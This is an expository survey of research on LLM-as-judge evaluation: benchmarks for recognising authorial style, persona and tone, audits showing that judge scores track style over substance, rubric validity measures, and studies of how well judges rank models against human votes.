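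Comparing every text with the same example can help an evaluator who has a clear standard. A magazine that wants stories like the ones it already publishes can show the judge one of them. But a judge that relies heavily on the example may mark down a good text that differs from it in ways readers would welcome. Human references can also be worse than a model's answer. Feng and colleagues found this in 10.5% of cases and replaced those references.

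## Recognising an author's style, a tone or a voice

Evaluators can use records of who wrote each text to check whether a judge recognises a particular writer. The most direct test of this ability is a benchmark by Jangra and colleagues at Columbia University and Microsoft. It has 636 items from eight kinds of writing: Amazon food reviews, abstracts of scientific papers, blogs, Enron emails, song lyrics, Reddit posts, Reuters news stories and short stories. The judge chooses which of two candidate texts is closer in style to a reference text, answering A, B, "Both" or "None". The prompt mentions tone, vocabulary, pronouns, quotation style and dialect.

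### One blogger in three settings

One author is a blogger who has just moved to Puerto Rico. The posts are full of slang and ellipses and end with variations on "B EZ you all". A text by this blogger can serve as the reference in three settings of increasing difficulty.

In the first setting, the right candidate is another post by the same blogger, and the wrong one is a different kind of text by someone else, such as a Reuters story. A judge can succeed just by noticing which candidate is a blog post, so the researchers treat this setting mainly as a sanity check.

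In the second, both candidates are blog posts, one by the same blogger and one by somebody else. The format no longer reveals the answer, but the subject still might, because individual bloggers tend to return to the same subjects.

In the third, GPT-4o writes both candidates. It reads the blogger's post about arriving in Puerto Rico and works out a request that could have produced it. It then answers that request twice, once with another of the blogger's posts as a style sample and once without. The right answer is the version written with the sample, which opens with "What's up, everyone!" and ends with the blogger's sign-off. The other version describes the move as "both an exhilarating and challenging experience".

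This pair is easy to tell apart, but many others are not. The same model wrote both texts in answer to the same request, and the researchers noticed that it often left out an author's ellipses, odd capital letters and slang, even when it had a sample of the author's writing.

| Method | Different kinds of writing | Different authors, same kind | Model text with or without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
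| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 75.0% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 67.9% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9% | 60.8% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 26.3% | 41.8% |
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| StyleDistance | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| Vote of five measures without an LLM judge | 91.4% | 72.5% | 68.2% |

GPT-4.1 was clearly the best judge in the first two settings. It dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

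### Word counts, style embeddings and votes

BLEU, an old measure from machine translation, counts the word sequences two texts share. It does not measure style directly, yet in the third setting it scored within 4.7 points of GPT-4.1, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Two texts can share phrases because of a writer's habits, such as a favourite sign-off, or because they cover the same subject. BLEU's 70.0% in the second setting is therefore a rough estimate of what a judge could score by matching phrases alone.

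StyleDistance is a style embedding, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts in a similar style get similar vectors. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the reference has a similarity of 0.8 with one candidate and 0.3 with the other, the method picks the candidate with 0.8.

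The difficulty is teaching an embedding to ignore subject matter. Wegmann and colleagues trained the second embedding in the test on sets of three Reddit comments. Two came from one author in different conversations, and the third came from another author in the same conversation as one of the first two. Training pulled the two comments by the same author together, even though the two on the same subject were by different authors.

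This works well when the styles are far apart. In the first setting, the right candidate was more similar to the reference than the wrong one by 0.69 on average. The difference fell to 0.19 in the second setting and 0.05 in the third, where the Wegmann embedding was right only 55.8% of the time.

Word-count measures and embeddings make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them by vote helps. When the candidates had different authors, two word-count measures (BLEU and ROUGE-1) disagreed on 22% of items, while ROUGE-1 and the embedding StyleDistance disagreed on 35%. In the third setting, a majority vote of three word-count measures and two embeddings was right 68.2% of the time, about the same as GPT-4.1, at almost no cost.

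Voting did not significantly improve on the best single judge, GPT-4.1, however. A panel of Qwen3-32B, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 averaged 78.6% over the three settings, compared with 81.5% for GPT-4.1 alone. The best combination, which weighted votes by each method's accuracy, reached 82.1%, not significantly higher than GPT-4.1's score. The researchers set those weights using accuracy on the benchmark itself and describe the result as an upper bound, not something an evaluator could expect on new texts.

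### Why small judges scored below chance

Llama-3.1-8B was right on 15.7% of items in the first and easiest setting, where random guessing would score 50%. Small judges often answered "Both" or "None", which the scoring counted as errors, so the low score does not mean that Llama systematically preferred the wrong text. If it was right half the time when it chose a text, it chose one on about 31% of items in the first setting and 84% in the third. That would explain why its score rose as the task got harder.

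When the researchers allowed only A or B, Llama scored 52.6%, 49.1% and 51.4% in the three settings. Forcing a choice removed the errors that came from not choosing, but Llama still showed no ability to tell styles apart. Asking for the original four answers in a structured data format lowered its average score.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because Llama's starting score in the first setting differs between two runs. It is 15.7% on all 636 items, or about 100 right answers, but 27.9% on the 572 items used in the prompt comparison, or about 160. Removing items cannot increase the number of right answers, so some other detail of the runs must have changed.

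An evaluator who sees a score far below 50% on a two-way choice should therefore check the raw answers before drawing conclusions about the judge. The judge may have answered "both", which could be sensible if the two drafts are similar.

### When the "closer" text may not be closer

In the third setting, the reference verdict favours the version that GPT-4o wrote with a sample of the author's writing, whether or not that version is closer to the author's style. GPT-4o may have ignored the sample or imitated it badly, in which case the version written without it could be just as close. Jangra and colleagues acknowledge this, but keep the setting because it resembles how people use writing assistants.

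A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a judge recognises the closer text with probability a, but the reference verdict is wrong for a share w of the pairs. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge's score is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w

GPT-4.1 was right 80.7% of the time with human authors. If it judged model-written text equally well, wrong reference labels on about 21% of pairs would lower its score to 67.8%. The actual share of wrong labels is unknown, so the drop from the second setting to the third can't all be attributed to the judge.

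People also had trouble with these pairs. Three annotators read a sample of an author's writing, a request and two model-written answers, then said which answer had better content, which was closer to the author's style and which they would use as a starting point. The agreement figures given earlier, 0.779 on content and 0.641 on style, come from these judgements. A repeat on 129 of the pairs a month later gave 0.736 on content and 0.615 on style.

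The figure of 0.641 does not show that people could usually see which text was closer, because "Both" was the most common answer to all three questions. If each annotator answered "Both" 80% of the time and otherwise picked at random among the other four options, two of them would agree on 65% of pairs without noticing anything about the texts.

Of 396 pairs, the three annotators chose one text over the other in only 91, 35 and 43. Even on those, no automatic method matched their choices well. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the same scale as kappa, was 0.08 for GPT-4.1 and 0.10 for the best word-count measure. Either the samples changed GPT-4o's writing too little for strangers to notice, or the annotators found such long texts hard to compare. Either way, the third setting is a poor basis for choosing between two good judges.

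Reddit posts and Enron emails are among the harder kinds of writing to recognise. Even the best combination of methods did only slightly better than chance on them in the two harder settings, falling to 53.6% on Reddit in the third. The researchers point to short reference texts and, for Enron, to colleagues at one company writing alike. Recognising Sam's emails is therefore one of the harder versions of the task for a judge.

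### Telling a person from a machine

Another way to test attribution is to ask which of two texts a person wrote. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, took 600 passages of 500 words and paired each author's real continuation with one by GPT-4o or Llama-70B. GPT-4o, as the judge, had to pick the real one. Abbas also used the Wegmann embedding for this task, picking the continuation closer in style to the opening passage.

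| Kind of text | Embedding, against GPT-4o text | Judge, against GPT-4o text | Embedding, against Llama text | Judge, against Llama text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% | 67% | 100% |
| Academic articles | 55% | 73% | 55% | 87% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% | 85% | 95% |
| News | 84% | 67% | 88% | 85% |
| Film and television scripts | 95% | 68% | 88% | 91% |
| Podcast transcripts | 100% | 33% | 100% | 50% |
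| All | 81.5% | 67.7% | 80.5% | 84.7% |

On podcasts, GPT-4o's accuracy of 33% over 100 transcripts was well below chance, so it usually mistook its own text for the human's. In one example, the real continuation kept the loose phrasing of speech, while GPT-4o's was polished and rhetorical. GPT-4o preferred the polished version, much as the judges of group conversations in *Style over Substance* preferred utterances that sounded like an AI assistant. Overall, GPT-4o's accuracy was 17 points lower against its own text than against Llama's.

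The judge's near-perfect score on fiction may be partly due to memorisation. The passages come from out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg, which were probably in GPT-4o's training data, so the model may sometimes have recognised the real continuation. It could also have used the plot, which the embedding is designed to ignore.

Abbas concludes that the two methods complement each other and suggests combining them, which fits the results of the voting experiment. But the study used only one judge and one prompt. The task also differs from telling two people apart, because a judge could do well by recognising machine-written text in general without learning anything about the author.

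### Measuring imitation without a judge

Researchers who study whether models can imitate a particular writer often avoid LLM judges altogether. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five texts by an ordinary author and a summary of a sixth, asked them to write the sixth in the author's style, and then applied four measures:

- A verification model says whether the imitation and the original have the same author.
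- An attribution model names the five likeliest authors out of 50 to 150.
- A style profile, built from countable features of vocabulary and grammar, shows whether the imitation is closer to the right author than to others.
- GPTZero, a commercial detector, says whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

The researchers first tested all four measures on human writing. This is a useful precaution, since a measure that fails on real authors can't show whether an imitation succeeded. The verification model was right 88% to 91% of the time, depending on the dataset. The attribution model ranked the right author in its top five for 80% to 96% of texts, the profile matched 69% to 82%, and GPTZero classified at least 99% as human.

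The table gives the results for imitations, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Measure | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same author as the original | 96.4% | 95.4% | 68.1% | 19.4% |
| Right author among the top five | 89.7% | 69.3% | 35.4% | 43.9% |
| Closer to the right author's profile | 60.1% | 72.1% | 71.8% | 82.7% |
| Taken for human writing | 8.5% | 36.8% | 10.9% | 9.0% |

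The two measures differ most clearly on blogs. The verification model accepted only about one in five imitations, but the style profile matched imitations to the right author as often as it did real blog posts. An evaluator using only one measure would conclude either that models can hardly imitate bloggers or that they do it very well.

The high verification scores for news and emails also need to be compared with scores obtained without writing samples. GPT-4o scored 93% on news and 85% on emails when it saw only the summary and none of the author's writing. Adding five samples raised these scores to 95% and 96%. Most of the score must therefore come from the content, or from features that all news stories and business emails share.

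These controls are also relevant to the doubtful verdicts in the benchmark's third setting, because GPT-4o wrote those texts too. When GPT-4o was given samples of an author's writing, the right author ranked in the top five for 60% of its emails, up from 29% without samples, and for 39% of its blogs, up from 17%. Samples usually bring GPT-4o's writing closer to the author's, so the benchmark's verdicts should be right on average, but many could still be wrong.

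Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, relied on embeddings, but compared six before choosing one. They formed 2,144 pairs of Amazon reviews by the same person and 2,144 pairs by different people, and measured how often the reviews in a random same-author pair were closer together than those in a random different-author pair. This happened 96% of the time with the best embedding, LUAR-MUD, and 88% with the worst, the Wegmann embedding. The other two studies that used the Wegmann embedding may therefore understate what embeddings can do, at least on text similar to these reviews.

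In that comparison, same-author pairs were 0.197 apart on average and different-author pairs 0.371, and a cut-off of 0.265 separated them best. Six models then each read three reviews by an author and wrote a new one about another kind of product. The share of reviews that fell below the cut-off was 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast and zero for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2.

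Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, its 200 reviews contained 743 sentences taken word for word from the authors' own reviews, nearly four per review. An instruction not to copy only lowered the number to 690. When the researchers split each author's six reviews into two halves, they found only 58 identical sentences between the halves across all 100 authors.

This problem could affect any style test that uses samples. An embedding or a word count will give a higher score to a draft that repeats the sample, and an LLM judge may do the same. Reusing a sign-off may be fair imitation, but if Sam asks for a new email and the draft copies whole sentences from an old one, it should not win for sounding like Sam. Checking for long shared passages before scoring would catch most of this copying.

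The study also shows that some authors are harder to test than others. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent authors out of 2,144, and even among these, five of the six models did worse with the less consistent ones. When a writer's texts vary a lot, both imitation and judging may fail because there is no steady style to copy or recognise.

### Broad labels for tone

Judges do much better when they only have to name a broad category. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, to label stories and compared its labels with human labels for 100 of them.

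| Label | Options | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | Nine, such as horror or romance | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Tone | Humorous, somber or neutral | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Style | Descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy | 89.3% | 91.7% |

With 100 stories, none of the differences between the columns is meaningful, so the judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because the researchers compared it with the annotators' combined verdict, which reduces the effect of individual errors. The paper's headline figures of 89.9% for the judge and 91.6% for people are higher because they also include checks such as whether the story is complete.

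These labels are very coarse. "Style" here only means whether description, action or dialogue dominates. Sam's warm and curt drafts would both count as neutral in tone, so a judge could label every email correctly and still be unable to tell the two apart.

### A character's persona

People who build role-playing chatbots want to know whether a reply is in character. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) was the first benchmark for judges of this. A judge reads two turns of dialogue from a novel, a Chinese screenplay or an educational video, and has to identify the second speaker from four or five profiles. In the novels and screenplays, the wrong profiles are deliberately similar to the right one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people.

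Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge that can't identify a speaker can't assess how well a chatbot plays a character. The argument is weaker in practice because a judge of role-play is normally told which character the chatbot is supposed to be. The researchers also kept only items on which another model, Qwen-max, had no more than 50% confidence in the right answer, so judges would probably do better on ordinary dialogue. The benchmark is still good evidence that judges miss clues about a speaker that people notice.

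In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) test LLM judges of persona fidelity, meaning how well a reply fits a character's personality and manner. A year after *PersonaEval*, they found no benchmark for such judges and built three. Two use personality traits. In the easy one, the judge scores a reply against the trait it was written to show, such as high agreeableness, and against its opposite. The hard one replaces the opposite with a different trait, such as high extraversion.

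GPT-5.4 gave the right match the higher score in 97.0% of the easy cases. In the hard cases, it had to score the right match above two wrong ones. It succeeded in 44.6% of them, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Some of the hard cases may have no clear answer, since a friendly reply can suit an extravert as well as an agreeable person.

To fix this, the researchers replace the single question with three, about what the reply is trying to do, how it treats the other person and how it is worded. For each question, the judge model assigns probabilities to "fits", "unclear" and "conflicts", and the score is the average probability of "fits" across the three. With this method, the open model Qwen2.5 rose from 36.5% to 68.2% on the hard cases, well above GPT-5.4 with a single question.

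Much of the gain seems to come from breaking ties, which the strict measure counts as failures. Judging from the published figures, Qwen2.5 tied on about 16% of the easy cases with a single question and on none with the new method. On a measure that gives half credit for ties, its score on the hard cases rose much less, from 71.7% to 80.9%. That is still a real gain, but GPT-5.4 already scored 78.9%.

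Neither benchmark is established yet, and studies of role-play often check their own judges instead. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) compared GPT-5.1's scores with those of two annotators on 200 queries and found correlations of 0.82 and 0.84, close to the 0.88 between the annotators. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), one author rated 50 items for each kind of test. For dialogue quality, the judge matched the author's score exactly 64% of the time and was within one point on a five-point scale 94% of the time. The second figure is easy to reach, since a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. Checks like these show that a judge suits one study's material, but they don't allow comparisons between judges.

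### How far apart the alternatives are

The results suggest that naming a broad tone, matching an author and separating two near-identical drafts differ considerably in difficulty. Percentages from different studies are not directly comparable, because the judges, the number of options and the effect of guessing vary. However, two studies each tested the same judge on very different alternatives and then on more similar ones. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.1% to 67.8% as the candidates became more alike, and GPT-5.4's fell from 97.0% to 44.6% when a neighbouring trait replaced the opposite one. Less reliable reference verdicts probably explain part of both drops.

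A judge that reliably tells a formal email from a casual one may therefore do little better than chance at deciding which of two imitations of Sam's writing is closer. Developers need the second kind of judgment more often, because they usually compare two versions of the same writing assistant.

### Brand voice

None of the judge benchmarks discussed so far has reference verdicts on whether a text fits a company's brand voice, the consistent way it addresses its customers. The nearest evidence comes from tests of tone and authorship, but neither is a close match. Tone tests use labels such as "humorous", while a brand guide may specify something narrower, such as "friendly but precise". Authorship tests involve attributing a text to one person. Judging brand voice is almost the reverse, because several employees usually write for one brand and the judge has to overlook their differences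 and notice what their texts share.

A voice also has to suit its readers, and automatic measures capture this poorly. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, asked 30 people to rate how well article summaries suited either children or busy managers, then to rewrite them. The ratings correlated only weakly with how much of the summary's meaning the rewrites kept (0.37) and how much of the wording they changed (−0.32). GPT-4o was also not a good substitute for the human participants. Its rewrites for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for the participants' rewrites.

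A company could build its own reference verdicts from drafts that its editors accepted or rejected. But editors also reject drafts for factual errors or legal risks, so the verdicts would measure voice only if the company recorded the reason for each rejection.

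## Whether judge scores measure what they are named for

A company that lacks clear verdicts on brand voice from its editors might have an LLM judge score every draft for it instead. Those scores may mostly reflect how polished the drafts are. Accuracy on single items can't rule this out, so some researchers audit whole evaluations. They check whether judge scores agree with other measures of the same models, and whether scores with different names contain different information.

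### Judge scores and tests of knowledge and safety

Feuer and colleagues studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of 500 difficult user requests in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. Developers often cite such scores as evidence that a training method makes models more helpful or less harmful. For eight leading models of the time, the researchers correlated both the judge's scores and human votes from Chatbot Arena with results on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of questions with fixed answers.

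| | LiveBench | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto (LLM judge) | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 0.65 | 0.68 |

LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.81 with the votes. The correlations in the table are positive, although Feuer and colleagues state in their abstract that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures. Eight models are too few to measure these correlations well, since the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.86. The votes don't correlate closely with the fixed-answer tests either, so part of the gap is a difference between what people like and what those tests measure.

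For a larger comparison, the researchers combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style), which has 152,380 questions on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then tested each of three versions of Llama-3-8B before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better answer in each of many pairs.

| Version | Judge score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
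|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score more than doubled for two of the versions, in one case from 18.0 to 40.8, but all three lost a little knowledge. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Magpie became 5 points safer, so the higher scores came with some real improvement, but not with improvement in every area.

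The names of SOS-Bench's scores can also mislead. "World knowledge" includes mathematics and coding. About 85% of the questions concern safety, and nearly half of those come from BBQ, a test of social bias. Only 740 questions test instruction following, so that score has a wide margin of error.

### How much style counts

In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues asked judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. They didn't tell the judges how to weight the five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between a model's score on one criterion and its overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

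Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style first. The correlations are consistent with that, but they could also arise if a judge formed an overall impression and then gave style a matching score. This could easily happen because the prompt defined style broadly, to include vocabulary, creativity, a friendly tone and the absence of formulaic phrasing.

Altering the answers is a better way to test what causes a judge's scores. The researchers rewrote the highest-scoring model's answers in several ways and measured how far its score fell. Repetitive wording lowered it by 8%, one important factual error per answer by 13%, extreme brevity by 63% and a sarcastic tone by 96%. Sarcasm lowered the score about seven times as much as the factual errors, but the changes weren't comparable. The sarcastic version was rude in nearly every sentence, although the prompt had asked for a friendly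 tone, while the wrong version changed a single fact. The brief version also left out advice that some users would want. The experiment shows that a judge can overlook a planted error, but it doesn't fairly measure how the judge weighs style against correctness.

All these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies have found similar problems elsewhere, such as the preference for assistant-like utterances in group conversations, but they don't repeat the comparison with SOS-Bench. One of them, *The effort halo*, is an audit by the software vendor Faros AI of judges that score code. Among patches that passed none of their tests, the highest average score (0.86) went to those from a model that had solved only 16% of all the tasks. Failed patches from a model that had solved 33% scored lower, although they looked closer to working when people read them.

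### Three scores with the information of one

Suppose Sam has four drafts of the email to Priya. Two are warm and two are curt, and one of each gives the wrong day for the dinner. Sam normally writes curtly. Two judges score the drafts out of 10 for style (does it sound like Sam?), correctness and safety:

| Draft | Judge 1: style | Correctness | Safety | Judge 2: style | Correctness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
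| Warm, right day | 3 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Warm, wrong day | 3 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Curt, right day | 9 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Curt, wrong day | 9 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 |

Judge 1's style score is unrelated to its correctness score. Judge 2's correctness score is always the style score plus 1, and its safety score is always half the style score plus 5. Any one of Judge 2's scores is enough to calculate the other two, so its style score adds no separate information. Judge 2 also gives some drafts higher safety scores than others, though none of the drafts could harm anyone.

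Scores for different qualities can be highly correlated even when the judge is accurate. If one chatbot writes well and gets its facts right while another does neither, accurate scores for style and correctness will rise and fall together. The four drafts reveal the problem with Judge 2 only because they include both good style with wrong facts and poor style with correct facts.

### Measuring whether a rubric works

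Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, turned these concerns into two measures and applied them to Arena-Hard-Auto with the same five criteria. The first, schematic adherence, asks how far a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the criteria. For each comparison i, a regression predicts the overall verdict o from the criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

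Adherence is R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the prediction explains. The researchers also tried a version of the prediction that included squares and products of the scores, and kept the better result.

| Judge | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
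| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues treat the unexplained share as a failure to follow the rubric. Some of it may come from judges following their prompt, which told them to decide how much each criterion mattered for the task at hand. A judge might go by correctness alone on half the questions and by style alone on the other half. Its scores would then determine every verdict, but if the two scores were unrelated and varied equally, one regression for all the questions would explain only 50% of the variation. If the two scores correlated at 0.8, it would explain 90%, so this objection matters less for judges whose criteria overlap. Unreadable output may also contribute, because DeepSeek-R1-32B failed to give usable scores in 13% to 17% of cases without reasoning, and the researchers recorded those as "no preference". Neither explanation seems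 large enough to account for an unexplained share near 90%.

Judge 2 in the email example would do very well on schematic adherence if its overall verdict were the average of its three scores. The second measure, psychometric validity, is meant to catch such a judge by asking whether each criterion holds together and differs from the others. It has four ingredients:

- Cronbach's α is high when a criterion's scores on different questions rise and fall together.
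- The cross-loading ratio compares how strongly a criterion relates to its own underlying factor with how strongly it relates to any other.
- The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) divides the average correlation between two criteria by the average correlation within them, so a value near 1 means the two are hard to tell apart.
- The failure rate φ is the share of missing or unusable scores.

After rescaling the first three to run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), the validity of a criterion is

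V = (1 − φ) × (α′ + D) / 2

where α′ is the rescaled α and D is the harmonic mean of the other two. The benchmark's overall score is the average of V over the criteria.

Correctness, completeness and style each had an α of about 0.90 or more but were only moderately distinct from each other. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Safety was the weakest criterion, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no usable safety score in 33% of cases. Conciseness was the most distinct, but it had little effect on the judges' overall verdicts.

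The index is lenient in two ways. With 500 questions, α reaches 0.91 even if the average correlation between questions is only 0.02. Because α′ makes up half the score, a criterion that duplicates another can still score 0.5. The correlations above 0.93 have a different weakness. The models in that run ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125M is probably worse than GPT-4 on nearly every criterion, so even a perfect judge would produce strong correlations.

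Correlations within single comparisons are more informative. A factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments in Feuer and colleagues' earlier study implies correlations of about 0.90 between style and completeness, 0.81 between style and correctness, and 0.14 between style and safety. GPT-4o's style score therefore had only a little information of its own. Human verdicts on separate criteria, such as PRIMEAPE's, could show how much overlap to expect from people.

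A score can also be distinct and consistent without measuring what the evaluator means by its name. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their evaluations when the definition differed from the one they applied by default. An evaluator who writes a policy into the prompt may therefore get scores for a different policy. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of safety judges in Chinese, reports that a model's score also depends on the judge's prompt and on how the evaluator counts disputed answers.

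### Ranking models with imperfect verdicts

Arena-Hard-Auto's last step converts its verdicts into chess-style ratings. The regression on GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores explained about 70% of the variation before this step and 99.8% after it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty. Some of the increase is expected, because averaging over hundreds of questions removes random noise. A regression on five scores also fits easily when there are only about a dozen models to rate. The version that adds squares and products of the scores reached 100%, but it has 20 terms and could fit any dozen ratings perfectly.

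Averaging does not remove errors that favour one side, as the earlier example with two chatbots showed. Suppose people prefer chatbot A to B, and both to C, by the margins below. One judge gets a random 30% of verdicts wrong. The other is always right when comparing A with B, but it is biased towards C's formatting and gives C a quarter of the comparisons that people award to C's opponent.

| | People | Judge with random errors | Judge that favours C |
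|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| A beats C | 65% | 56% | 49% |
| B beats C | 55% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct verdicts | | 70% | 90% |
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C | C, A, B |

The judge with 90% accuracy ranks the worst chatbot first, while the judge with 70% accuracy gets the whole order right. But its random errors shrink every lead to 0.4 of its size, so it needs about 2,400 questions to separate B from C, compared with about 380 human votes.

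*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that a judge that treats all models alike will rank them correctly when scores have two levels, such as pass and fail, but may not when scores have three or more. For example, suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3 and marks half of the answers that deserve a 3 down to a 2, whichever model wrote them. One chatbot's answers deserve a 1 in 40% of cases and a 3 in 60%, an average of 2.2, while another's always deserve a 2. The judge gives the first an average of 1.9 and the second 2.0, which reverses their order.

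*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested judges directly on ranking systems. Its 48 judges were eight reward models and four differently prompted versions of each of ten language models. Each judge scored the answers of 63 systems to the 500 Arena-Hard requests, about 1.5 million scores in all. The paper compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's votes on difficult English prompts.

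The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall's τ of 0.83, meaning it ranked about 91% of pairs of systems in the same order as the voters. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best prompt and averaging method for each model. The prompting method mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Asking for a direct score generally worked better than asking for a comparison with a GPT-4 answer, although GPT-4o did best with comparisons.

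Judges that did better on RewardBench did not always rank systems better. Gera and colleagues caution that they used slightly different prompts from RewardBench, and that developers may have tuned some reward models to it. But they also found that one reason for the difference was bias towards particular systems, which accuracy on single items would miss. They define a judge's bias towards a system as the average gap between the system's win rate according to the judge and its win rate according to people. Most judges favoured Athene-70B, often ranking it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges with larger biases tended to rank systems less accurately (r = −0.56).

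Some judges also exaggerated real differences between systems. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. Exaggeration makes the win rate inaccurate, but it can help an evaluator rank systems correctly with fewer questions, and judges that exaggerated more tended to rank systems more accurately (r = 0.55).

### Rankings from current judges

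Han and Kim's preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026), had less favourable results. Five judges compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests. Unlike in JuStRank, the judges saw the same answers that people had voted on.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's τ | Pairs of systems in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
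| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim predicted that rankings would stay stable despite poor agreement on single verdicts, with a median τ above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. Judges that agreed with voters more often also ranked the systems better, so verdict agreement was a useful guide to ranking quality here, although a kappa of only 0.27 was enough for a good ranking.

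Luna erred systematically in favor of Anthropic's systems, scoring them 0.245 higher than voters did on a scale from 0 to 1. Voters had ranked these three systems last. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to settle on the human preference in 16 of the 23 pairs of systems where that preference was clear. Haiku and Flash-Lite each settled on it in 22 of the pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair. Han and Kim ran Luna with reasoning switched off, so the result may reflect that setting more than the model.

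Writing tasks may be even harder for LLM judges. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that judges' rankings of models typically had a rank correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels. Different judges also often ranked the models differently. A judge that ranks chatbots well on general requests may therefore be a poor choice for ranking their marketing ideas.

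### Doubts about the reference ranking

These rankings use human votes as the truth, but style also influences those votes. When Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, recalculated its ranking to separate the effects of style and substance, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on difficult prompts, and JuStRank uses votes on this kind of prompt as its reference. A judge could therefore match the original ranking partly by favouring the same formatting as the voters. Gera and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no single human preference.

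Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Progress Illusion* that researchers validate judges under conditions quite unlike those in which developers use them, and that they should validate judges on systems of similar ability. A judge can get a high τ on JuStRank's 63 systems largely by separating strong ones from weak ones, just as pairs with an obvious winner raised agreement on MT-Bench.

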